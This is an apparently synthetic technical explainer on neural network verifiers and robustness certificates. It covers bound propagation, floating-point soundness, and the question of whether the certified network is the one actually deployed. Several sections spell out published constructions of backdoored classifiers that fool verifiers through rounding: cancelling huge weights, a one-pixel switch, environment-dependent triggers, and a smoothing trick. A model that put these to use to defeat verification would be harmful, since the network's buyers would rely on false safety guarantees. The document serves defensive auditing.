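# Soundness of neural network verifiers and independently checkable robustness certificates

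## What a robustness certificate claims and what has to be trusted

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Classifiers have a known weakness in that a change too slight for a person to notice can give a wrong class the highest score. There are too many possible pictures to rule out such changes by testing, so neural network verification tries to rule them out by proof. Its tools are *verifiers*, programs that try to prove or refute a property of a network for all inputs in a stated region. More than a dozen exist, and since 2020 their developers have competed in the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

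A robustness *certificate* is a vendor's statement, based on a verifier's result, that a named network keeps its correct answer for every input within a stated radius of named inputs. The buyer, such as a defence ministry or a hospital, receives this statement, perhaps with a few files, and has to decide whether to accept it. The statement may be false because somebody cheated. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that misled every verifier they tested. An unnoticed mistake can also make the statement false. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran popular verifiers on problems with known answers and found several doubtful numerical tolerances and a programming bug.

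### The property

Write x0 for a named input, t for its correct class, ε for the radius, and N_i(x) for the score that the network gives class i on input x. The network is *locally robust* around x0 if

for every x with |x_j − x0_j| ≤ ε in each coordinate j: N_t(x) > N_i(x) for every class i other than t.

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition for image classifiers. The region is a box, so all pixels may change at once, each by at most ε up or down and independently of the others.

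The definition is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. A certificate for 1,000 test pictures covers 1,000 small boxes, and the next picture from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. This is hard to fix because usually nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so small regions around known data stand in for one, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The guarantee also depends on the choice of t. Szász and colleagues take t to be whatever class the network assigns to x0. An acquirer will want t to be the true class, because under Szász and colleagues' definition a network that calls a tank a tractor throughout the box counts as robust.

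The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. There is one margin for each rival, so a network with ten classes has nine. The network is robust around x0 if every margin stays positive over the whole box.

Verifiers look for a *counterexample*, an input inside the box on which some margin is zero or negative. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that the verifier found one. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. If the verifier gives up or runs out of time, the answer is "unknown".

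### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
margin = 3 − h1 − h2

The named input is (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The margin is 3 at the named input, and the verifier has to check whether it stays positive over the whole square.

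*Bound propagation* computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every value a neuron can take. The simplest version, which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes, propagates a box (one range per neuron) through the network. If a layer computes Wz + b and z lies in a box with centre μ and half-width r, the output lies in a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each range gives the new range. In the example, each sum has centre 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so both sums lie in [−2, 2], both neurons in [0, 2], and the margin in [−1, 3].

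A lower bound of −1 does not settle whether the margin stays positive. The margin could be −1 only if h1 and h2 were both 2, but h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where h2 is 0. The bound is loose because the interval calculation treats the two neurons as independent.

Tighter bounds keep some of that link. Over [−2, 2] the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line z/2 + 1. Putting this line in place of both neurons gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the margin is at least 1 − x1, which is never below 0. That is closer, and still not enough, because a margin of exactly 0 would be a tie. (Szász and colleagues count a tie as safe, and under their definition the proof would be finished here.)

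The remaining step is to split the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise, and in either state it is a linear function. Two neurons make four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3 − 2·x1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | 3 − x1 − x2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | 3 − x1 + x2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 3 | 3 |

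The true minimum is 1, so the property holds, but splitting alone does not prove it for the top row. With both neurons active, plain intervals still put each of them in [0, 2] and again give a lower bound of −1. The proof also has to keep h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 as equations and add them, so that x2 cancels. Linear programming, the standard method for finding the smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, does this in general. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all modern verifiers use linear programming, either through their own code or an external solver.

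A verifier can also split the inputs. If the square is divided into quarters, plain intervals give a lower bound of 2 on the two left-hand quarters and 0 on the two right-hand ones. Dividing each right-hand quarter into four raises the worst bound to 0.5, which is enough to prove the property without linear programming but requires ten boxes. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ones, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

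*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases until simple bounds settle each one. The program keeps a list of regions and takes them off one at a time. If the lower bound on the margin over the region is positive, it discards the region. It also evaluates the network at some point in the region. If the margin there is zero or less, the point is a counterexample and the search ends with "sat". If neither happens, the program splits the region and puts the pieces back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the result is "unsat". *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme.

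The number of cases can double with each neuron, so two neurons make four cases and a hundred could make 2^100, about 10^30. Isac and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks and simple linear properties, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Much of the work in designing modern verifiers goes into tightening bounds early enough to avoid most of the splits.

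### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never answers "unsat" when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, because in the example they return "unknown" for a property that holds. Adding branch and bound makes a method complete for ReLU networks in theory, but a proof may take too long in practice. Competition organisers, for example, stop each run after a fixed limit, often a few minutes.

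Unsoundness matters much more to an acquirer than incompleteness, because it can leave the acquirer with a certificate for a network that an attacker can fool, whereas incompleteness can deny the vendor a certificate for a network that is robust. A complete method can still be worthless. Szász and colleagues observe that a plain search for adversarial inputs counts as complete if it declares the network robust whenever it finds none, since it will never find a counterexample where none exists. A vendor who writes "our red team found no successful attack" is offering a method of this kind. Brix and colleagues likewise note that a failed attack does not imply that the property holds.

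### Why "unsat" is the hard answer to check

If the constant in the example were 1.5 instead of 3, a verifier should answer "sat" and might supply the input (1, 0). Anyone can check this by running the network once, which gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and a margin of −0.5. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the point or whether its code has errors. It is conclusive as long as the acquirer runs the delivered network on the equipment that will run it in use, since rounding on that equipment may change the result in a borderline case.

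With the 3 restored, the answer is "unsat", so there is no counterexample to run through the network. The point (1, 0) gives a margin of 1, but that does not establish the margin at (0.9, −0.4). Trying every input is impossible for a network of realistic size. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and if each may change by up to two grey levels in either direction, the box can contain 5^784 images, roughly 10^548.

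The VNN-COMP organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they have had to design the rules around this asymmetry. In 2021 they settled contradictions between tools by majority vote. Since 2022, a tool that answers "sat" has had to produce its counterexample (Brix and colleagues). In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through one fixed version of the software that executes the networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that answers "unsat" submits no comparable evidence. Its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a wrong answer goes undetected if all the tools miss the same counterexamples.

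A robustness certificate consists entirely of "unsat" answers.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a certificate is everything that must be correct for the certificate to be true. When the certificate rests on an ordinary verifier run, the base consists of the network file, the property file, their parsers, the algorithm, the code that implements it, any external solver, the arithmetic, the hardware, and the match between the network the vendor analysed and the one it delivered.

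The network file is normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that lists a network's operations, their connections and their weights. ONNX has no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence and referred readers to other software for details of several other operations. They also describe the conversion of a trained network into ONNX as largely manual and unverified. A working group has been drafting precise definitions for a subset of the format since 2024, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the group has announced no release date.

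The property file is normally written in VNN-LIB, a small logical language for describing what would count as a counterexample. For the two-neuron network, the file needs four bounds on the inputs and one condition on the output, margin ≤ 0. For a small image classifier with ten classes, Cordeiro and colleagues put the length at a couple of thousand lines, and whoever writes the file has to negate the property by hand. Mistakes can be hard to spot. If one line sets a lower bound above the matching upper bound, the region is empty and contains no counterexample, so even a sound verifier will return "unsat". The radius can also be in the wrong units. If the system divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a radius of 0.03 in the file is a radius of only 0.0075 in the picture.

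Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Version 2.0, which VNN-COMP introduced in 2026, supplies a grammar, a semantics and ready-made parsers. It also requires whoever writes a property to declare the type of its numbers. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact and ignore rounding. An acquirer who finds that type in a vendor's file therefore knows, before running anything, that the certificate may not account for rounding errors.

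The user must also trust the verifier itself. Its algorithm may not give a proof. For example, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for large networks that its developers describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees. The code may differ from the algorithm, and outsiders cannot always read it. Many verifiers also pass part of the work to an external solver, and Szász and colleagues warn that such solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness. Of the six highest-placed tools in 2026, only Vibecheck, in second place, lists no commercial or closed-source licence requirement. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT list a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi, CORA and NNV need the commercial package MATLAB, and PyRAT has its own closed-source licence.

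Beneath the code lie the arithmetic, which rounds, and the processor that carries it out.

The ninth part lies outside the verifier. A vendor trains a network in one program, exports it, perhaps compresses it, and installs it on other hardware. An error at any of these steps can mean that the certificate applies to a different function from the one deployed. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TorchLean* that a certificate for the wrong exported graph is still a certificate, and they list common sources of error, including tensor layout, padding, preprocessing and the version of the operator set. Files with such errors may load and run without any warning.

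Improving the verifier cannot fix a wrong property file or a mismatched network, so an acquirer has to inspect both in any case. For the parts in between, the acquirer can rely less on the vendor in three ways. It can test the verifier by running it on networks known to have counterexamples and checking whether it ever returns "unsat". It can recompute the result by running a different verifier on the same files and on other machines. Or it can ask for a proof, a file that records the verifier's derivation so that a much smaller program can check every step without repeating the search.

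## Checking whether the verifier's arithmetic is safe

A verifier's algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it is not. The soundness proof usually assumes exact real numbers, but the program uses *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53, or about sixteen.

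### How rounding produces a false "unsat"

Imagine a computer that keeps only three decimal digits, and a network whose margin is

3.76 − 1.12·h1 − 1.12·h2 − 1.12·h3

where all three neurons can reach 1.12 at once. The exact minimum is 3.76 − 3 × 1.2544 = −0.0032, so a counterexample exists. The computer rounds each product from 1.2544 to 1.25, subtracts the three of them and gets +0.01. A verifier on this machine would answer "unsat". Real machines keep more digits, but they also add up hundreds or thousands of terms per neuron, and the errors of one layer feed into the next.

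Verifiers that use a linear programming solver can also be unsound because of the solver's *tolerance*. Floating-point arithmetic rarely allows an exact fit, so solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below this tolerance, commonly around a millionth. When the constraint describes the network or the box, the slack is mostly safe, because a larger region makes a spurious counterexample more likely and a false "unsat" less likely. The slack is dangerous when it affects the multipliers the solver uses to prove the minimum. When both neurons of the earlier two-neuron network are active, the margin is 3 − 2·x1 and x1 is at most 1. The solver multiplies x1 ≤ 1 by 2 to show that the margin is at least 1. The multiplier has to be exactly 2, or x1 does not cancel. If the tolerance allows a multiplier of 1.999999, the solver drops a leftover term of 0.000001·x1 and reports a minimum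 of 1.000001, which is too high. The error is tiny here because x1 is at most 1, but it would be thousands of times larger in a network whose neurons take values in the thousands.

The worst errors come from adding a small number to a very large one. In single precision, the next number after 2^24 = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between them and rounds back to 2^24, so

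2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double.

In single precision, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 instead of 1, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Double precision fails in the same way at 2^53. The order of operations matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in either format. If the class depends on a result lost to rounding, the verifier and the network can disagree on the class.

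### False certificates for ordinary networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors yield false certificates for networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network and the box as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints and, in this case, a yes/no variable for each undecided ReLU. Gurobi then solves the MILP in double precision.

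They trained two small classifiers for robustness, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 output channels, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The MNIST network was provably robust on 94.63% of test images at radius 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% at radius 2/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

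The search looks for a picture on which the property only just holds, so that rounding can tip it over.

1. Take a test picture that MIPVerify certifies and darken it by multiplying every pixel by a factor below 1. Adjust the factor until MIPVerify still certifies the picture but refuses one darker by about one part in ten million.
2. Find the point in the box around the darkened picture where the margin is lowest. To do this, raise the margin that the property demands, little by little, until MIPVerify returns a counterexample to the stricter demand.
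3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to patches of that counterexample, stay inside the box, and keep each change that lowers the margin when the network actually runs. Stop after 1,000 rounds.

Jia and Rinard started from 32 images per dataset and ran each network with five convolution routines on CPU and GPU, for 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST, they found that the running network misclassified an image inside a box that MIPVerify had certified. Each routine had at least eight such failures. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors than the others, had the most, with 32.

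These 82 cases do not refute the certificates for the original test pictures, because the search first moved each picture to the edge of robustness. They do show which margins are too small to rely on. The third step succeeded in all 35 cases where the running network's margin started below 8.3 × 10^-7, and 18 of those margins were already negative. The largest starting margin at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10^-4. An acquirer who knows only that the verifier returned "unsat" cannot tell whether the margin was 10^-7 or 2.

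*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacks the certified radius without first darkening the input or otherwise changing it or the model. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If rounding makes the computed distance slightly too large, a thin shell of inputs lies inside the claimed radius but across the boundary. The attack moves x to the boundary by the shortest route and tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers there. It succeeded on more than half of random linear classifiers, on up to 23% of MNIST images for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and on up to 15% for a neural network with a radius from a bound-propagation verifier.

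Those rates rely on computing the attacker's distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may underestimate it. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead, the rates were lower but still above zero. The violations are often tiny, for example in the thirteenth decimal place. Few buyers would worry about so small an error in the radius, but a dishonest vendor can make it much larger.

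### Networks built to defeat the verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network around the lost small term. It has one input x between 0 and 1, a slope σ below −2 and a very large weight ω:

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(1 + σ·A)
C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)
score of class 1 = C
score of class 2 = ReLU(1 − 2·C)

For x up to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1 and class 1 wins. For larger x, C drops to 0 almost immediately and class 2 wins. A verifier run on the whole range should therefore find both classes. But if ω exceeds 2^53 and the solver adds the terms in the order ω + 1 − ω, it gets 0, and class 2 appears to win everywhere. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so it still gets C = 1 for x up to 0.5. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 values of σ, each with 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70. Every time, MIPVerify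 wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, so they also split it into smaller weights that multiply to the same value across a chain of layers. With 50 layers, the weights need to average only about 2.1. This version fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers whenever ω was above 2^54, and in more than 92% of trials at exactly 2^54.

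The construction can also serve as a switch inside a real MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. That pixel is black in every MNIST picture, so tests on the dataset never trigger the switch. But at radius 0.1, the box around every test picture contains pictures that do, so the network is not robust on any test picture. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for only 4.38% of the test pictures, the same percentage as for the network without the switch.

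Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary trials of four other verifiers. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, gave the right answer on the small network but could not process the large one. Neurify reported the tampered classifier as safe on all 1,000 pictures, nnenum on 180 of 980 and RefinePoly on 33 of 980. RefinePoly made these errors even though it combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, a method claimed to be sound for floating-point operations. A vendor's claim that its bounds are floating-point sound therefore gives little assurance if a solver makes the final decision.

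Ordinary adversarial attacks found the one-pixel switch quite easily, and one of them succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures. When the designers changed the trigger to a pattern of bright and dark pixels in a 3 by 3 corner, the success rate of the same attacks fell below 3%, the same as on the clean network.

Their proposed defence is to change every weight w by a random amount of at most 10^-9·|w| before verification. This barely affects ordinary networks, and the clean classifier's figure stayed at 4.38%. In the tampered network, the two huge weights no longer cancel exactly. For ω = 2^54 they leave a remainder of the order of 10^7, which is far too large to be lost in rounding. If the remainder is positive, the switch still works but the solver can now detect it, and verification exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the pictures. If it is negative, the switch stops working. Each happens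 about half the time, so one clean result is weak evidence that the original network is clean, but the chance that ten independent perturbations all disable the switch is about one in a thousand. Alternatively, the acquirer can certify and deploy the perturbed network itself.

This defence takes little effort, and an acquirer who has the weights can apply it without the vendor's help. But it counters one particular attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist. Jia and Rinard, for example, built a network that fools CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier with no MILP solver. CROWN proves that a certain neuron is never active, which is true in exact arithmetic. The network compares that neuron's value with a constant of 10^-7, and when the network runs, rounding errors alone can push the value above the constant. Jia and Rinard add that a few harmless-looking layers can scale the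 resulting scores to a normal range.

Even a formal proof of the verifier may not prevent false certificates caused by rounding. Some certifiers rely on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as the input moves. They accept an input if the top score leads every other by more than this constant times ε. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that an adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii, even from a certifier with a formal correctness proof, because that proof concerns real numbers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) had expected rounding errors to stay very small because these networks are designed to have small Lipschitz constants.

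### The same failure in randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* does not analyse the network's layers at all. It adds random noise to the input many times, typically 100,000, and takes the class that the network returns most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability at least p, then no change to the input of Euclidean length below

r = σ·Φ^-1(p)

alters the majority, where Φ^-1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p is an estimate from samples, the certificate itself is only probable, usually with a permitted failure rate of 0.1%. The distance also differs from the per-pixel radius of a box. Smoothing is popular because it works on large networks that other methods cannot handle.

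The formula assumes that noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap so much that the network cannot determine which picture a copy came from. Voráček and Hein violated this assumption with a one-line classifier that returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, where a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic, it always returns 1. In floating-point arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back nearly always leaves a number unchanged if that number was produced by adding noise to a, but other numbers often lose their last digits. The classifier returned 1 for practically all noisy copies of a and for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certified class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around a, although the point 0 is 0.82 away and belongs to class 0.

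Voráček and Hein apply the same trick to images. They describe a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. A vendor who knows the test set could use this classifier near the test images and a normal network everywhere else. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test. Jin and colleagues had earlier carried out floating-point attacks on certified networks, and Voráček and Hein read those results as a sign that false smoothing certificates exist.

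Their corrected procedure defines the noisy picture as one whose pixels are rounded to whole grey levels. It computes the probability of each level in advance with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, then draws levels directly using random 64-bit integers. Because it never adds floating-point noise to the picture, rounding leaves no trace for a network to detect. On the one-line classifier, the procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

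For images, the correction adds little time and barely changes certified accuracy. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and a picture from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, took 8.67 instead of 8.65. Certified accuracy was 60.0% instead of 60.2% (at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25). The times assume that the vendor draws the noise once and reuses it for every picture. With fresh noise for each picture, they rise to 31.7 and 129 seconds. Each certificate is still valid on its own when noise is reused, but one unlucky draw can make many of them wrong at once. An acquirer has little reason to accept an uncorrected smoothing certificate for images.

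### Remedies and their costs

Verifiers based on bound propagation can use *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range still contains the exact one. In the three-digit example, each product of 1.2544 becomes 1.26 and the lowest margin comes out as −0.02, so the verifier can no longer prove the false property. Outward rounding takes extra computation and loosens the bounds, which will sometimes turn a true "unsat" into "unknown". It also has to be implemented carefully. Zombori and colleagues noticed that ReluVal widened its intervals by a fixed constant, whatever the size of the numbers, and suspected that an attacker could exploit this.

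Outward rounding can also cover the rounding of the deployed network if the analysis is based on how that network computes. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format would void the guarantee, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. For Lipschitz certificates, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* gives a check that is sound for the network's floating-point execution. The check lowers certified accuracy only slightly on all the models tested except the CIFAR-10 one.

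Switching from single to double precision is easy and makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it doubles memory use and, on many GPUs, greatly reduces speed. It makes accidental false certificates much rarer but does not stop an attacker, who only has to replace 2^24 with 2^53. Zombori and colleagues also point out a reverse attack: if the verifier is more precise than the network, a vendor can design a network that misbehaves only through a rounding error that the verifier never makes.

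Exact rational arithmetic stores every number as a fraction and never rounds. The fractions grow longer during the computation, and Jia and Rinard doubted that exact solvers would be fast enough for problems as large as those neural networks create. Every step that prepares the problem for the solver would also have to be exact. The result would apply to a network that computes exactly, but they knew of no deep learning library that ran one. Exact arithmetic is more practical for checking a finished proof than for finding one. Jia and Rinard considered a solver with directed rounding more feasible. They also suggested restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that the network can round every small error away. This eliminates the rounding problem but requires training a different network.

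The easiest remedy is a safety margin. The vendor can verify at radius 0.1 and claim 0.09999, or require the certified margin to exceed a small threshold. Both papers that examined this idea reject it as a guarantee. Jia and Rinard note that a vendor can rescale the scores freely, so a fixed threshold is meaningless by itself. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius, because the error grows with the number of features and operations.

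A threshold is meaningful if it comes from an error calculation for the network in question. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the error in summing n products in any order is at most roughly n·u·S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is 2^-24 in single precision and 2^-53 in double. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and S = 100 may be off by as much as 0.006 in single precision, and later layers can magnify this. The true error is usually far smaller, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. For neuron C in the network of Zombori and colleagues, with ω = 2^54, n is 3 and S is about 2^55, so the error bound in double precision is about 12, while the neuron's correct value is 1. An acquirer who calculated this bound would reject the certificate, even without knowing about the attack.

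### Which tools claim floating-point soundness

Only one of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT, claims floating-point soundness. Its developers write in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it maintains "correctness and floating-point soundness on CPU". This claim is limited to CPU runs, but PyRAT also uses GPUs, in particular for larger ReLU networks, and it ran on a GPU machine in the competition. A vendor who cites PyRAT should therefore say whether the certificate comes from a CPU run. Because PyRAT is closed source, most acquirers will have to trust the claim or test it.

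The other 12 descriptions make no such claim. They are short, so the tools may still account for rounding, but an acquirer should not assume a protection that the developers do not mention. The entry for α,β-CROWN, the winner, says only that it runs on CPU and GPU "with 32-bit or 64-bit floating point", so naming the tool in a certificate does not specify which format was used.

Competition results do little to show whether a verifier's arithmetic is safe in borderline cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so "sat" and "unsat" could both count as correct for the same problem. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region. A tool still received full points if the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 10^-4, but tools that had answered "unsat" lost no points.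 Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

### Questions for the vendor

An acquirer can learn a lot about whether the verifier's arithmetic is safe by asking the vendor a few questions. A vendor that ran the verifier properly should be able to answer all of them from its logs.

- In which number format did the verifier compute its bounds, on which processor, and did it round outward? "Single precision on a GPU, no outward rounding" is a common and honest answer. It means that the certificate holds for exact arithmetic at best.
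- Did an external solver decide any of the "unsat" answers? If so, the vendor should give its name, version and tolerances, and say whether the verifier recomputed the solver's bounds with safe rounding or simply took them over.
- What is the smallest certified margin over all the named inputs, and how large can the rounding error be? The acquirer needs both numbers. If the verifier prints only "unsat", the vendor can replace the condition margin ≤ 0 in the property file with margin ≤ τ, for a τ above the calculated error, and run it again. Inputs that fail the second run should come off the certificate.
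- How large is S at its largest, over all neurons and all inputs in the certified boxes? Looking for single large weights is not enough, since a vendor can spread them over many layers.
- Do the answers stay the same when every weight changes by a random relative amount of up to 10^-9? An acquirer who has the network file should repeat this test several times itself.
- If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, how did the vendor draw the noise, what failure rate did it allow, and did it reuse the noise across inputs? For images, the vendor should have used a corrected sampler.

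## Checking that the certified network is the one that runs

A vendor can answer all of these questions well and still deliver a false certificate. Safe arithmetic in the verifier makes the certificate true of the network as a mathematical function of real numbers. But the acquirer runs a program that only approximates this function, on hardware and libraries that the verifier may not have accounted for.

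Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its "unsat" answers are true of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and *practical soundness* if they are true of the network as it runs in its *deployment environment*, meaning the hardware, libraries, number formats and order of operations. A deployed network may return slightly different scores for the same input on different runs, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order. For practical soundness, the correct class must therefore score highest for every input in the box that the machine can represent, and in every result it can return.

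Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not close this gap, because the deployed network still rounds.

### The order of additions

Addition of real numbers is associative, so the grouping of the terms makes no difference to the sum. Floating-point addition is not, as the earlier example with 2^24 showed. In double precision the same thing happens at 2^53:

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds 1,000 products, and the ONNX file does not specify the order. A single processor thread often adds them one after another, while a GPU typically splits them into groups, sums the groups in parallel and combines the subtotals. The grouping can depend on the library, the processor, the memory size and the *batch size* (the number of network inputs processed at once).

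Cordeiro and colleagues list other reasons why one ONNX file computes different functions on different machines. GPU software may switch between several convolution algorithms, including Winograd. Frameworks may merge neighbouring layers to save time, and mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX runtime, the program that executes ONNX files, does not.

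Outward rounding does not automatically cover these differences. Suppose the verifier and the deployed network both use double precision and follow the same rounding standard, but add the same three numbers in different orders. The verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2^53. Both additions are exact, so outward rounding does not widen the range, which is the single number 2^53 + 2. The network computes (2^53 + 1) + 1, rounds away each 1, and gets 2^53, which is outside that range.

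### What the propositions assume

Szász and colleagues turn this example into propositions about sums of constants that the computer can store exactly. They deliberately chose an easy case. Every neural network contains sums, so a method that fails on these sums cannot be practically sound for networks in general.

They first prove that interval analysis with outward rounding always produces an interval containing the exact sum. If the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives the deployed program's smallest possible result, the interval also contains that result. The same holds for the largest. The proof assumes that the verifier and the deployed program use the same number format. If the program always adds in one order and the verifier uses the same order, interval analysis is practically sound.

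The negative result assumes that the deployed program may add numbers in any order, using standard floating-point arithmetic with any fixed rounding mode. Under this assumption, there are always some numbers and some order of adding them for which the verifier's range misses a possible result. The sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 proves this for the usual rounding mode.

Sorting the numbers doesn't help find the order of addition that gives the smallest or largest result. Adding 2^53, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 with the largest first gives 2^53 + 6, because each 1.25 rounds up to 2. Adding the small numbers first gives 2^53 + 4. Sorting also fails with other rounding modes and other numbers. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order is NP-hard, because a very similar problem is known to be.

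The same limits apply to more elaborate bound propagation. For a plain sum, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval analysis. DeepZ and RefineZono add error terms to their ranges, but Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting ranges can also miss a possible result.

The assumption that any order is possible matters to an acquirer because a real machine uses far fewer orders. The negative result rules out a general guarantee for an unknown environment, but it does not show that any particular certificate is false.

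### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To test verifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues modified an MNIST classifier so that the environment, not the picture, determined whether it gave its normal answers or wrong ones. Part of such a network is designed to compute a value that differs between environments, and the network uses this value to switch between the two behaviours. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly in a harmless environment, but only 0.11% in an environment that triggered the wrong answers.

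Some networks were sensitive to the number format and others to the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive ones in eight environments on one desktop computer, varying the library (PyTorch or Flux), the processor (CPU or GPU) and the batch size (one or ten images). They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images at radius 0.1. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

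| Trigger | Environments in which the network failed | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | those with the chosen format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

A configuration that missed the trigger typically certified 94 to 97 of the 100 pictures, as it did for the unmodified network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected the easy trigger only because their own computations happened to activate it.

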